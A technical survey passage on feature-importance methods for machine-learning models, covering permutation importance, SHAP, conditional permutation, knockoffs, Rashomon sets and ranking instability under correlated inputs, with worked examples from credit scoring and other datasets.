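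Linear models lose this protection when they include interactions. Borgonovo and colleagues predicted Boston house values with a linear regression that included products of pairs of inputs. The model explained about 92 per cent of the variance in the test data. The share of land zoned for large lots had a permutation score of about 220, although the variance of house values was only about 84. When the researchers allowed only realistic replacement values, the score fell to 0.72, and property tax and access to highways became the most important inputs.

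SHAP gave equally strange results for this model. For a house with a predicted value of 6, it attributed 448 to property tax, and one of the predictions used to compute that score was −1000 for the house. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected, so it is hard to predict which type of model will extrapolate badly.

Extrapolation also makes it possible to deceive an auditor. Mase and colleagues describe work by Slack and others in which an algorithm made unfair predictions about real people. LIME and SHAP could still rate it as fair because of its predictions about artificial cases. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) presents a statistical test that detects when extrapolation has made permutation scores unreliable. If the scores fail the test, the analyst still needs another way to rank the inputs.

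### How correlated inputs share credit

Suppose a second loan officer treats income and spending as two signs of wealth. Her score is 0.5 × income + 0.5 × spending + 0.6 × years at the current address. All three inputs have a variance of 1, and years at the address is unrelated to the other two. A model has learned her rule exactly.

Shuffling income increases the model's squared error by 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, and so does shuffling spending. Shuffling years at the address increases it by 2 × 0.6² = 0.72, so years at the address ranks first. But if the analyst shuffles income and spending together, so that each applicant gets both values from the same other applicant, the error increases by 1.9. Wealth matters most to this model, but both inputs that measure it rank below years at the address. The problem would be worse with more measures of wealth. If there were ten identical measures with weights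 of 0.1, shuffling one would increase the error by only 0.02, while shuffling all ten together would increase it by 2.

Sadeghi and Karami (2026), in *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS-WISE photometric classification*, found this pattern in a model that classifies astronomical objects as stars, galaxies or quasars. Three of its inputs were an object's apparent radius, the logarithm of that radius and roughly the reciprocal of that radius, so all three carried the same information. Their individual permutation scores were 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0005, but shuffling all three together gave a score of 0.0021, three times the sum of the individual scores.

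An input that has no effect on the outcome can also appear important if the model learns to use it as a substitute for one that does. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) describes a simulation in which only one of two perfectly correlated inputs determined the outcome. The fitted model gave each half of the total importance. These scores describe the model accurately, since it does use both inputs. But the data don't determine how the model should divide its reliance between them, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining often reverses the order of such inputs.

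In the first bank example, conditional SHAP gave credit to spending, which the model does not use. Zhu and Apley calculated how the average squared scores in such a case depend on the correlation ρ. The input the model uses scores 1 − 3ρ²/4, and the one it does not use scores ρ²/4. At ρ = 0.9, these scores are 0.39 and 0.20. As ρ approaches 1, both approach 1/4, and the ranking no longer separates the two inputs.

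### The Bank of England simulation

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on a staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank of England tested how much correlation affects rankings in practice. They generated two artificial data sets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. The inputs were independent in one data set and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. They chose many weak correlations and a few stronger ones to resemble credit and economic data.

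They fitted four models to each data set: linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting (which builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones) and a neural network. They then ranked each model's inputs with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, and compared the rankings with the true weights. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If a method ranked ten inputs correctly except for putting the top one last, the correlation would be 0.45.

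Cickovic and Serafino repeated the process 500 times and reported agreement for the top ten inputs. With independent inputs, agreement was close to 1 for every method. With correlated inputs, the medians typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and agreement varied much more between runs and was sometimes negative. In many runs, one of the three most important inputs dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while inputs with little or no true importance moved up.

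### Did the explanations fail, or the models?

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that these methods can hide what drives a model's behaviour. But they compared the rankings with the weights that generated the data, and a fitted model may not have learned those weights. If a forest relied on a correlated substitute for an important input, a perfect explanation would rank the substitute highly, and that ranking would count as an error in the simulation. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) discusses this difficulty and favours tests on models simple enough to read, so that the explanation can be compared with the model's own rule.

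Other simulations suggest that the fitted models cause much of the error. Permutation methods did not exaggerate the importance of correlated inputs when Hooker and Mentch applied them to the true formula rather than to a fitted model. *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation* (Liang, Jemielita and colleagues, 2024) used the same formula with 1,000 data sets at each level of correlation. Linear regression coefficients ranked the inputs correctly at every level, but permutation importance applied to a random forest ranked the correlated inputs too high.

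With 50,000 rows, the Bank of England's linear regressions should also have come close to the true weights, unless the noise was very large. Running the four methods on the true formula would show how much error remains when the model is right. Even then, it would be hard to attribute some of the error to either the model or the explanation method, because a forest makes the odd predictions about impossible cases but the explanation method supplies those cases.

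The 50 inputs form 1,225 pairs. Their median correlation was 0.20, so about 600 pairs had higher correlations, some of them much higher. The simulation shows that a realistic mixture of correlations harms the rankings, but it doesn't show that correlations of 0.20 would do so by themselves.

A bank that wants to know why people default can't rely on the ranking, whether the fault lies in the model or the explanation. An auditor who wants to know what a particular model does can conclude less from the simulation. The auditor can also conclude less from an earlier Banco de España study, *Accuracy of explanations of machine learning models for credit decisions*, in which SHAP identified the relevant inputs in artificial loan data better than permutation importance did.

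### More realistic replacement values

Conditional permutation, also called conditional feature importance, avoids most impossible cases because its replacement values fit the other inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues rescale every input to a normal distribution and predict each one from the rest. To replace an applicant's income, they take the income predicted from her other inputs, add the prediction error of a random applicant, and convert the result back to the original scale. The new incomes are as realistic as the real ones if the rescaled inputs jointly follow a normal distribution.

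A drawback of conditional importance scores is that the analyst must also model how the inputs depend on one another. But in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) proved that these scores correctly identify inputs that add nothing to the others if either the predictive model or the model of the inputs is valid.

Conditional scores fall as correlation rises because they measure only the information that an input adds to the others. In a linear model with standardised inputs, two inputs with correlation ρ each score 2β²(1 − ρ²), where β is the input's coefficient. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the correct conditional scores for Hooker and Mentch's ten inputs. As the correlation between the first two rose from 0 to 0.9, their scores fell from 0.167 to 0.033, below the 0.044 of an independent input with a coefficient half as large.

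LOCO, which refits the model without the input, measures the same thing. Hooker and Mentch proved that for linear models the two scores differ only by a factor of about 2. Refitting doesn't require modeling the inputs, but it does require a new model for each input. *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* (2024) reduces this computation by starting from the existing model and stopping the retraining early.

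In data on hourly bicycle rentals, Hooker and Mentch found that temperature seemed important when they shuffled its values, but quite unimportant when they also retrained the model. The other inputs may have contained most of the same information, so temperature could still affect how many people rent bicycles.

Zhu and Apley regard these low scores as a serious flaw, because an input's effect on the model's output doesn't shrink when the input is correlated with another. They propose a score based on accumulated local effects. To compute it, they divide an input's range into narrow intervals and measure how the output changes across each one, using the other inputs of real cases that fall there. They then add up the changes and take the variance of the result. This method evaluates the model close to real data, needs no refitting, and gives a score of β² in a linear model, whatever the correlation.

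Borgonovo and colleagues tried a similar score, and it gave the two correlated inputs the same importance as independent inputs with the same weight. That result is wrong by their standard, which is the information an input adds, but correct by Zhu and Apley's.

### Knockoffs

A knockoff is an artificial copy of an input that has the same correlations with the other inputs but contains no extra information about the outcome. The analyst replaces the real input with its knockoff and measures the rise in error. Ideally, the knockoff would be uncorrelated with the original, but this is impossible when the inputs are strongly correlated. If income has a correlation of 0.9 with spending, its knockoff must too, and two variables that are both this strongly correlated with spending must also be correlated with each other.

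Liang and colleagues studied two normally distributed inputs with a positive correlation ρ, using a standard way of constructing knockoffs. They proved that each knockoff is uncorrelated with its original when ρ is 0.5 or less. Above that, their correlation is 2ρ − 1, which is 0.8 when ρ is 0.9. Replacing an input with such a similar knockoff barely changes the predictions. In their simulations with a correctly specified linear model, the knockoff scores ranked the correlated inputs correctly when ρ was below 0.5 but too low when ρ was above 0.5.

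Conditional permutation has a similar limit, because any realistic replacement for a highly correlated input has to resemble the original. At ρ = 0.9, the replacement income has a correlation of 0.9² = 0.81 with the real one.

Other ways of constructing knockoffs also have limits. *Power of Knockoff* (2020) analyses a case where an input and its knockoff are equally correlated with the outcome at correlations of −0.5 or below, so the method can't reliably select the real one, though a different construction avoids this problem. Knockoffs can also disagree with conditional permutation. On the Boston data, Borgonovo and colleagues found that knockoffs reduced the score for large lots from about 220 to 54, while conditional permutation reduced it to 0.72. The two methods should agree if their assumptions about the data hold, so those assumptions probably failed.

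### SHAP for correlated inputs

Conditional SHAP also uses realistic values, but it requires estimating how the absent inputs depend on the present ones for every possible subset. *Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues, 2026) makes this manageable by sampling subsets and assuming the inputs jointly follow a normal distribution. By default, it replaces absent inputs with their expected values, which gives the exact average output for a linear model but not generally for other models.

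They tested the method on two medical data sets, with 768 and 303 patients, and on two small artificial ones. Its scores closely matched KernelSHAP's and were more stable. The match is weak evidence that the method handles correlation properly, because KernelSHAP treats inputs as independent, the assumption they set out to correct.

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) adds confidence intervals to conditional SHAP. In a simulation with 500 cases and independent inputs, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 91 to 96 per cent of the time.

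Conditional SHAP measures how much knowing an input helps predict the model's output, so an input can score low even when it strongly affects the output. Suppose the model is income − spending + 0.5 × years at the address. People who earn more also spend more, so knowing someone's income barely helps predict income minus spending. Zhu and Apley's formula gives income an average squared score of 0.06, compared with 0.25 for years at the address, although income has twice the weight.

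Giving credit to unused inputs can be useful for studying fairness. Mase and colleagues developed *cohort Shapley*, which uses only real cases. It measures how the average prediction changes as one narrows the data to people who resemble a given person on more and more inputs. They used it to study how race was related to COMPAS risk scores, even though the model had not used race as an input. The user has to decide what counts as similar, and exact calculation takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs.

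### Scoring groups of inputs

Analysts can avoid dividing credit among correlated inputs by shuffling them as a group. The table compares the methods on the second loan officer's model, in which spending always has the same score as income.

| Method | Income | Years at address | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.50 | 0.72 | How much does the model rely on this input, including in impossible cases? |
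| Conditional permutation | 0.10 | 0.72 | How much does the model use what only this input reveals? |
| Knockoff | 0.10 | 0.72 | The same, with an artificial copy as the replacement |
| LOCO | 0.05 | 0.36 | How much worse would a new model be without this input? |
| Conditional SHAP, average square | 0.28 | 0.36 | How much does this input reveal about the prediction? |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.25 | 0.36 | How much does this input change the output near real cases? |
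| Permutation of income and spending together | 1.90 (both) | 0.72 | How much does the model rely on whatever the group measures? |

Only the group score ranks wealth above years at the address, but it doesn't divide the credit between income and spending. Cickovic and Serafino recommend reporting importance by group, but note that defining meaningful groups can become a research task in itself when many inputs are correlated. Shuffling a group can still create impossible cases if its members are correlated with inputs outside it.

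A group of inputs can have a high joint score even if some of them aren't useful. When Sadeghi and Karami removed redshift, a measure of how far an object's light has shifted towards longer wavelengths, the joint score of the three size inputs rose from 0.0021 to 0.1422. The model now relied heavily on size. Yet adding inputs calculated from the radius did not make the model more accurate, because the original measurements already included the radius.

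A group can also score lower than its members. If the model is income − spending, shuffling either input alone gives a score of 2, but shuffling both together gives only 0.4, because their effects mostly cancel out. If future applicants resemble past ones, the group score is a good guide to how much these inputs will affect decisions. If prices rise faster than wages, spending could increase while income stays the same, and the individual scores would better indicate how much the model's output could change.

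## Can one ranking be faithful, stable and complete?

Models that predict about equally well can rely on different correlated inputs, as the bank's two loan models did. Suppose the bank gives past borrowers a repayment score that equals 0.5 × income + 0.5 × spending, plus random noise with a variance of 1. Income and spending again have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A model that has learned this rule exactly has an average squared error of 1. A model that uses only income, with a weight of 1, has an error of 1.05, and so does one that uses only spending. The first model ranks the two inputs equal, the second ranks income first and the third ranks spending first, but the bank couldn't reliably tell the models apart by testing them on a hundred loans.

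### The range of importance across good models

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed reporting how much an input's importance varies across all the models that predict well. They collect every model of a chosen type whose expected error exceeds a reference model's by at most a tolerance ε. They call this collection a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

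For each model in the set they compute its *model reliance*, which is permutation importance written as a ratio:

MR(f) = error of f after shuffling the input / error of f before shuffling

A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the input, and a value of 2 means shuffling it doubles the error. *Model class reliance* is the interval from the lowest to the highest value across the models in the Rashomon set.

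In the bank's example, with linear models and a tolerance of 0.05, the model that ignores income has a reliance on it of 1. For the model that uses only income, shuffling income raises the error from 1.05 to 2.95, a ratio of about 2.8. Income's interval therefore runs from about 1 to 2.8. Spending has the same interval, so the intervals give no reason to rank either input above the other.

*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) records each good model's reliance on all the inputs together. This can show that a model relying heavily on income must rely less on spending, which separate intervals for each input can't show.

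Fisher and colleagues used their method to study the COMPAS risk scores, whose formula is secret. They calculated the lowest and highest reliance on race and sex possible among models that predicted the scores fairly accurately. They concluded that race, sex and any unmeasured stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of these models relies on race as much as COMPAS does, so that the range includes the value for COMPAS. Nobody can check that assumption without seeing the formula.

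### The theorem and its proof

In May 2026, Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads turned the problem into a theorem. *The Attribution Impossibility* defines three properties that a ranking of inputs might have:

- *Faithful* to a model: whenever the model gives one input a higher importance score than another, the ranking puts it higher.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model under consideration.
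- *Complete*: for every two inputs, the ranking puts one above the other, with no ties.

Completeness in this sense is unrelated to whether SHAP scores add up to the model's output. The theorem also differs from the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns what people can infer about a single model from its scores.

The theorem assumes that correlated inputs have the *Rashomon property*, meaning that for any two inputs in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. According to the theorem, no ranking can then be complete, stable and faithful to every model.

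Suppose that model A scores income above spending and model B scores spending above income. A complete ranking must rank one above the other, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models. Whichever order it uses, it is unfaithful to one of the models, so no ranking can have all three properties. This proof works for any importance score, so switching from permutation importance to SHAP, or from marginal to conditional SHAP, does not help if the scores still have the Rashomon property.

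Interchangeable inputs usually have this property. If income and spending play the same role in the data-generating process, swapping them throughout a model that relies more on income produces one that relies more on spending and predicts equally well on average.

### Boosted trees, Lasso and random forests

How unevenly a model relies on two similar inputs depends on the fitting method. In gradient boosting, each tree is trained to correct the errors left by the trees before it. Suppose the first tree splits applicants by income because income happened to fit the training data slightly better than spending. The tree predicts one value for everyone above the split and another for everyone below. The remaining errors depend on how far each person's income is from their group's average, so another split on income will tend to correct them slightly better than a split on spending. This small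 advantage can build up over many trees.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) tested this account in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, using simulated data with 50 inputs in ten groups of five. As they added trees to a single model, its importance scores became steadily more concentrated on one member of a correlated group. When they instead averaged scores across separately trained models with the same total number of trees, the concentration stayed flat.

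*The Attribution Impossibility* derives a formula for the imbalance. If the first tree removed everything that income could explain, spending would retain only the part of its signal that income cannot predict, a share of 1 − ρ². Assuming that the two inputs receive splits in proportion to their remaining signals, the ratio of their importance scores is

1 / (1 − ρ²)

At a correlation of 0.9, this ratio is 1/0.19, or about 5.26, so out of 100 splits, income would get 84 and spending 16. The researchers then counted splits in real boosted models, each with 100 trees, trained on 2,000 simulated cases. The table shows how many times more often the models split on the favoured input than on others in its group. Depth is the largest number of splits between the top of a tree and a prediction.

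| Trees | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 |
| One split | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 |
| Depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.90 |
| Depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.49 |

The formula greatly overestimates the imbalance at high correlations, partly because a single split can't remove everything an input explains. For a normally distributed input, the best single split captures only 2/π of the variance, about 64 per cent. The researchers therefore changed the formula to 1/(1 − αρ²) and estimated α from the data. With α = 0.60, it gives 1.95 for one-split trees at a correlation of 0.9, close to the measured 1.99. No such correction works for trees of depth 10, which were already very uneven at a correlation of 0.3, so correlation explains little of their imbalance.

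A small imbalance doesn't make the order stable, because a ratio of 1.3 still puts one input first, and retraining can change which one. *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends trees of depth 3 because they had the lowest ratios. But in a separate test of 27 settings, including that depth, the order of inputs correlated at 0.9 flipped at least 47 per cent of the time in every setting.

Lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes some weights to exactly zero. For two identical inputs, weights of 1 and 0 incur the same penalty as 0.5 and 0.5. When inputs are nearly identical, chance differences in the data can therefore lead Lasso to keep one and drop the other. With unlimited data, Lasso would give income and spending equal weights in the bank's example, because the two are interchangeable in the problem, which has only one solution when their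 correlation is below 1. *The Attribution Impossibility* therefore overstates the effect when it says that Lasso keeps exactly one member of a correlated group, so that the ratio is infinite at any correlation above zero.

A random forest trains each tree separately on its own random sample of the data, so an early tree's choice doesn't affect later trees. If each of 100 trees chose at random between two interchangeable inputs, each input would typically be chosen about 45 to 55 times. With 10,000 trees, each would typically be chosen about 4,950 to 5,050 times. The ratio of the two inputs' scores approaches 1 as the forest grows, but the scores are rarely exactly equal, so a complete ranking still places one input above the other based on a tiny difference.

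### How often do rankings flip?

The three researchers also surveyed 77 public data sets, mostly from a collection used to compare machine-learning methods. They trained 20 boosted models on each one, changing only the random seed, and ranked each model's inputs by SHAP. For every pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5, they computed the *flip rate*, the share of models that put the pair in the less common order, which can be at most 50 per cent. They counted a data set as unstable if at least one pair had a flip rate above 10 per cent, meaning at least 3 of the 20 models.

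By this definition, 52 of the 77 data sets, or 68 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 56 to 77 per cent), were unstable. The share was 35 per cent among data sets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93 per cent among those with 20 or more.

*The Attribution Impossibility* opens by saying that the most important feature changes in 68 per cent of the data sets, but the survey did not measure that. It counted a data set if even one pair of features was unstable, including a pair near the bottom of the ranking. In German credit records, for example, the pair the researchers flagged was the applicant's type of job and whether they had a telephone, neither of which was among the four most important inputs.

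The paper calls 68 per cent a conservative lower bound because 20 models often miss an unstable pair. If a pair's true flip rate is 10 per cent, the survey has only a 32 per cent chance of counting it. The paper elsewhere gives this chance as about 60 per cent, but by its own calculations that is the figure for a true rate of 15 per cent. The survey can also overcount. A pair with a true rate of 5 per cent has a 7.5 per cent chance of being counted as unstable, so a data set with ten such pairs would have about a 54 per cent chance of being counted if the pairs were independent. Data sets with more inputs have more pairs, which probably accounts for some of the difference between 35 and 93 per cent. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 68 per cent.

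The researchers studied one data set of breast tumours in more detail. Two measurements of a tumour's size, its "worst perimeter" and "worst area", had a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48 per cent. When each model was tested on different patients, which also changes SHAP scores, 162 of the 435 pairs of inputs had flip rates above 10 per cent. The number fell to 102 when the researchers used the same test patients for every model.

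Inputs within a group can swap places while most of the ranking stays the same. In the simulation with ten groups of inputs, Caraker and colleagues repeatedly trained single models on fresh data. Even when inputs within a group were correlated at 0.9, the resulting rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.958, and the order of the groups hardly changed. On the tumour data, where many inputs measure size and shape, the average rank correlation was only 0.376.

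### When is the order a coin flip?

The theorem is correct, and the researchers checked its proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. But it follows almost directly from the definitions. A stable ranking can't depend on the model, so it can't match two models that disagree. The researchers acknowledge in the appendix that this is just the definition of the Rashomon property. In practice, the conflict is between describing one model, for which a ranking should change when the model does, and describing what a whole class of models has in common.

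The theorem also doesn't say how often good models disagree. *The Attribution Impossibility* describes the ranking of correlated inputs as a coin flip, but this holds only if the inputs are truly interchangeable. Otherwise, the flip rate is approximately

Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Δ is the average gap between the two inputs' scores over many retrained models, σ is the standard deviation of that gap from model to model, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the average gap is zero, the flip rate is 50 per cent. If the gap equals the noise, the rate is 16 per cent, and if the gap is twice the noise, it is about 2 per cent.

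Across 1,325 correlated pairs from six data sets, this formula was accurate when the gap was at least half as large as the noise. For smaller gaps, where the order should be closest to random, it predicted an average flip rate of 40 per cent, but the measured rate was 18 per cent.

Correlation between two features isn't enough to make their ranking unstable. Among 32,581 loans from Lending Club, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age had about three times as much importance, and the models agreed on the order. The rankings of the other correlated pairs in those data were also stable.

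It is less clear how much the effects of two inputs must differ to prevent flips. Two simulations in one paper both used a correlation of 0.9 and true effects of 1.1 and 0.9, but the flip rate was 48 per cent in one and zero in the other.

### Averaging over retrained models

One way to get a more stable ranking is to train several models, average each input's importance scores, and report a tie when the averages are too close to separate. One version of this method, DASH, trains 200 models with varied settings, discards those that predict poorly, selects up to 30 that use the inputs in different ways, and averages their SHAP scores. Retraining one model with different seeds and averaging the scores worked just as well. In the ten-group simulation at a correlation of 0.9, both approaches raised the rank correlation between repeated runs from 0.958 to about 0.977. A single model with as many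 trees as all the DASH models combined did worse than an ordinary one, at 0.938.

Reducing the flip rate to 5 per cent takes about 2.71 × σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the gap and σ is the noise. Three models are enough if the gap equals the noise, but the two tumour measurements need about 120 because their gap is only 0.15 times the noise. Averaging 25 models reduced their flip rate from 45 to 30 per cent. The reported rate with 50 models was zero, but the experiment had only 50 models in total. If they were drawn without repeats, every average of 50 used the same models, so the ranking could not have flipped.

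Averaging can't produce a stable order for interchangeable inputs. The difference between their averages shrinks as more models are added, but either input is still equally likely to come out ahead, so a rule for ties is needed. The researchers divide this difference by its standard error and report a tie if the result is below 1.96. With five models, this rule may report a tie between inputs that differ substantially. With thousands, it may rank one of two equally important inputs above the other because of a chance pattern in the data that all the models were trained on.

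Caraker and colleagues measured how much of this variation remains by varying the data and the training seed separately in a simulation. For a single model, the seed caused about 41 per cent of the variation in importance scores, and the data caused 38 per cent. After averaging, the seed's share fell to 16 per cent and the data's share rose to 74 per cent. A bank can average out the effects of its training seeds, but its importance scores will still depend on which borrowers it happened to lend to.

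### Partial orders

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) showed in *Partial Order in Chaos* that averaging importance scores across models can hide a legitimate disagreement between them. They simulated an outcome in which x1 and x2 played identical roles, x3 mattered less and x4 had no effect. They then trained five neural networks and used SHAP to explain a prediction for a case where x1 and x2 were equal. Four networks ranked x2 above x1, but the fifth, which was the second most accurate, ranked x1 higher. The average scores were 4.65 for x2 and 3.90 for x1, so averaging ranked x2 above x1 when they should have tied.

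Their alternative is to keep only the statements that hold for every good model. Both x1 and x2 rank above x3 in all five networks, so those two statements remain. The order of x1 and x2 varies between networks, so the result doesn't rank them against each other. It leaves out x4 because its effect is positive in some networks and negative in others. The result is a *partial order*, which ranks some pairs and leaves others open. It is incomplete, but every statement in it is true of every model in the set.

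For some types of model, including linear models and random forests, Laberge and colleagues can check agreement across the whole Rashomon set rather than a handful of trained models. They tested this on house prices, allowing models an extra error of 200 dollars. The cheapest house had no garage, which lowered its predicted price in the best-fitting model. The direction of this effect differed among other good models, so the explanation omitted it. They had already removed strongly correlated inputs because they expected these to cause more disagreement, so this example doesn't show how much of a ranking would remain in data like the bank's.

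The user also has to choose the tolerance. If it is too small, the set contains too few models to reveal real disagreements, and if it is too large, the models may agree on almost nothing. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that existing importance measures for whole Rashomon sets are also unstable when the data change, and proposes a replacement.

### Confidence intervals for ranks

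Even the ranking for a single fixed model is uncertain, because analysts estimate importance scores from a limited number of cases. Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, give each input a range of possible ranks. They define its true rank as the rank it would have with scores computed from unlimited cases.

Their method compares every pair of inputs. For SHAP, it takes the difference between the two inputs' absolute scores in each case and tests whether the average difference is clearly above or below zero, adjusting for the number of comparisons. Suppose there are seven inputs, and income scores clearly higher than three of them and clearly lower than one. Income's interval then runs from second to fourth place, because at least one input ranks above it and at least three rank below. If the tests' assumptions hold, a 95 per cent confidence level gives at least a 95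 per cent chance that all the inputs' intervals contain their true ranks.

Neuhof and Benjamini used a model of bicycle rentals to demonstrate the problem. When they computed SHAP scores from random samples of 50 cases, "working day" ranked above "month" in about 69 per cent of samples and below it in about 29 per cent. Their intervals for the ranks reflected this uncertainty and were narrower with 1,000 cases. In simulations, the intervals were wider than necessary, because they nearly always contained all the true ranks when the target was 90 per cent. An exception was data with extremely long tails, for which the method can't guarantee coverage.

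These intervals don't normally account for changes from retraining the bank's model. To include those changes, one can treat each retrained model's importance scores as a single observation. Neuhof and Benjamini did this with random forests trained on different samples of the COMPAS data. With only ten models, the ranks of several inputs remained uncertain.

### Explaining one deployed model

Suppose the bank rejects an applicant using the model that relies only on income. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give the main reasons for a rejection. *The Attribution Impossibility* warns that these reasons can depend on the training seed. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, the researchers trained 25 models. For 43 per cent of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the models did not all give the same top reason.

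The researchers recommend basing the reasons on an average over many models because the average is more stable. But in the bank's example, averaging over models that use income and models that use spending would assign importance to both inputs. The bank would then tell the applicant that her spending had counted against her, even though the model that rejected her didn't use it. She needs a ranking that is faithful to the deployed model, even if another model would have given a different one. Confidence intervals for ranks show which parts of that model's ranking are well established, but they don't replace her individual scores because they concern the model's average behaviour.

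The same distinction applies to auditors. *The Attribution Impossibility* argues that using SHAP to check whether a model relies on a stand-in for race can be no more reliable than a coin flip, because two auditors who each retrain the model may reach opposite conclusions. But they would be examining different models, so both could be right. An auditor who examines the deployed model doesn't have this problem, but the findings may no longer hold once the bank retrains it.

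If the bank wants to know why people default, it would learn from any of the three methods (ties, partial orders or model class reliance) that its records cannot separate income from spending.

A bank that wants its explanations to be both stable and faithful could instead change the model, by training many models and basing decisions on their average prediction. Laberge and colleagues note that an averaged model's SHAP scores equal the average of the individual models' scores. This holds for the positive and negative scores of each case, but not for the average absolute scores used in rankings. The averaged explanation would describe the model that made the decision, and retraining would change it less. The bank would have to run all the models for every application, and it should still report a tie between inputs as similar as income and spending.

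## What does a high importance score allow you to conclude?

An applicant who learns that income has a high score in her case usually wants to know whether earning more would improve her result, which depends on how the model would respond to a different input. The bank may want to know whether low income makes people default, which is a question about the world. Either could draw the wrong conclusion from a high score, even if the score is faithful to the model and the ranking stays the same after retraining, though *The Attribution Impossibility* found that retraining often changes the order of correlated inputs.

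### From a score to the model's response

Suppose the bank offers subsidised loans and ranks applicants by a priority number that depends only on income. Incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 10, in tens of thousands of dollars. Under model A, priority equals income up to 5 and 10 − income above 5. Under model B, priority is 1.5 × income − 5. An applicant has an income of 6.

| | Model A | Model B |
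|---|---|---|
| Her priority | 4 | 4 |
| Average priority | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| SHAP score for income | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Her priority if her income were 7 | 3 | 5.5 |

With only one input, any complete method must give that input the whole difference between her output and the average, 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. More income would raise her priority under model B but lower it under model A, even though her score is positive under both. She can't tell from her priority and her SHAP score which model she faces.

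Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Suppose a rule uses an importance score to predict whether the output rises or falls. Its *sensitivity* is the probability that it predicts a rise when the output rises, and its *specificity* is the probability that it predicts a fall when the output falls. Someone who ignores the score and guesses "rises" with probability q has a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q, which add to 1. Models A and B produce the same score, so any rule must predict a rise with the same probability q for both. It is correct for B with probability q and for A with probability 1 − q, the same as guessing.

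The same construction works for other scores and other kinds of behaviour. One can fix a model's behaviour for incomes near 6, then change its output for much higher or lower incomes until the average, and therefore the score, reaches any chosen value. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because adding functions of the other inputs to A or B does not change income's score. The theorem therefore covers every complete and linear method, including marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients, provided that the set of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet.

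The theorem also applies to two common uses of importance scores. One is *recourse*, which means telling a rejected applicant what to change. The other is checking whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as a watermark on a photograph.

A score near zero is no safer to interpret, because the feature may still affect the output. Under model A, income scores 0 for someone with an income of 2.5 because their priority is exactly average, yet one more unit of income would raise it by 1. Bilodeau and colleagues question a study of clinical trials that treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that an eligibility criterion had no effect. A criterion can also have a Shapley value of zero if it improves the result when applied alone and worsens it by the same amount when combined with another, because the value averages over both situations.

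The proof concerns the worst case, so it shows that misleading models exist but not how often banks or hospitals end up with one. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight data sets, in which SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing. These results suggest that the problem also occurs in practice, although eight data sets can't establish how common it is.

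Two exceptions are important in practice. First, if the applicant knows that the model is linear, she can recover its slope by dividing her SHAP score by the difference between her income and the average, which gives 1.5 / (6 − 5) = 1.5 for model B. The sign of the score is still not enough, because someone with an income of 4 would have a score of −1.5 under model B even though earning more would raise their priority. Second, for an infinitesimal change, the gradient gives the right answer by definition. The gradient isn't a complete method, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

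A gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, but real changes are larger. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked how much an explanation adds for someone who already knows the prediction. They call an explanation *informative* if it rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other cases. By this definition, a gradient is uninformative if all we know about the model is that it is smooth, or even that its slope never exceeds some limit, because the slope could still change immediately on either side of the applicant's income.

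A gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change. Suppose the slope is 1 and can change by at most 0.5 per unit of income. One extra unit of income then raises the output by 0.75 to 1.25.

Günther and colleagues found the same pattern for marginal SHAP, which is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees with a fixed maximum depth. An applicant's SHAP scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs for cases that share at least one input value with her. A deep enough tree can put each of a thousand other people in a tiny compartment of their own and give them any predictions without changing her scores. A tree of depth 3 can't do this because it has at most eight compartments.

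They also showed that SHAP can be uninformative for some quite simple models when two inputs always have equal values. The scores then depend on the model's outputs for combinations of values that never occur. An explanation counts as informative if it rules out some possible models, even if it doesn't answer the applicant's question.

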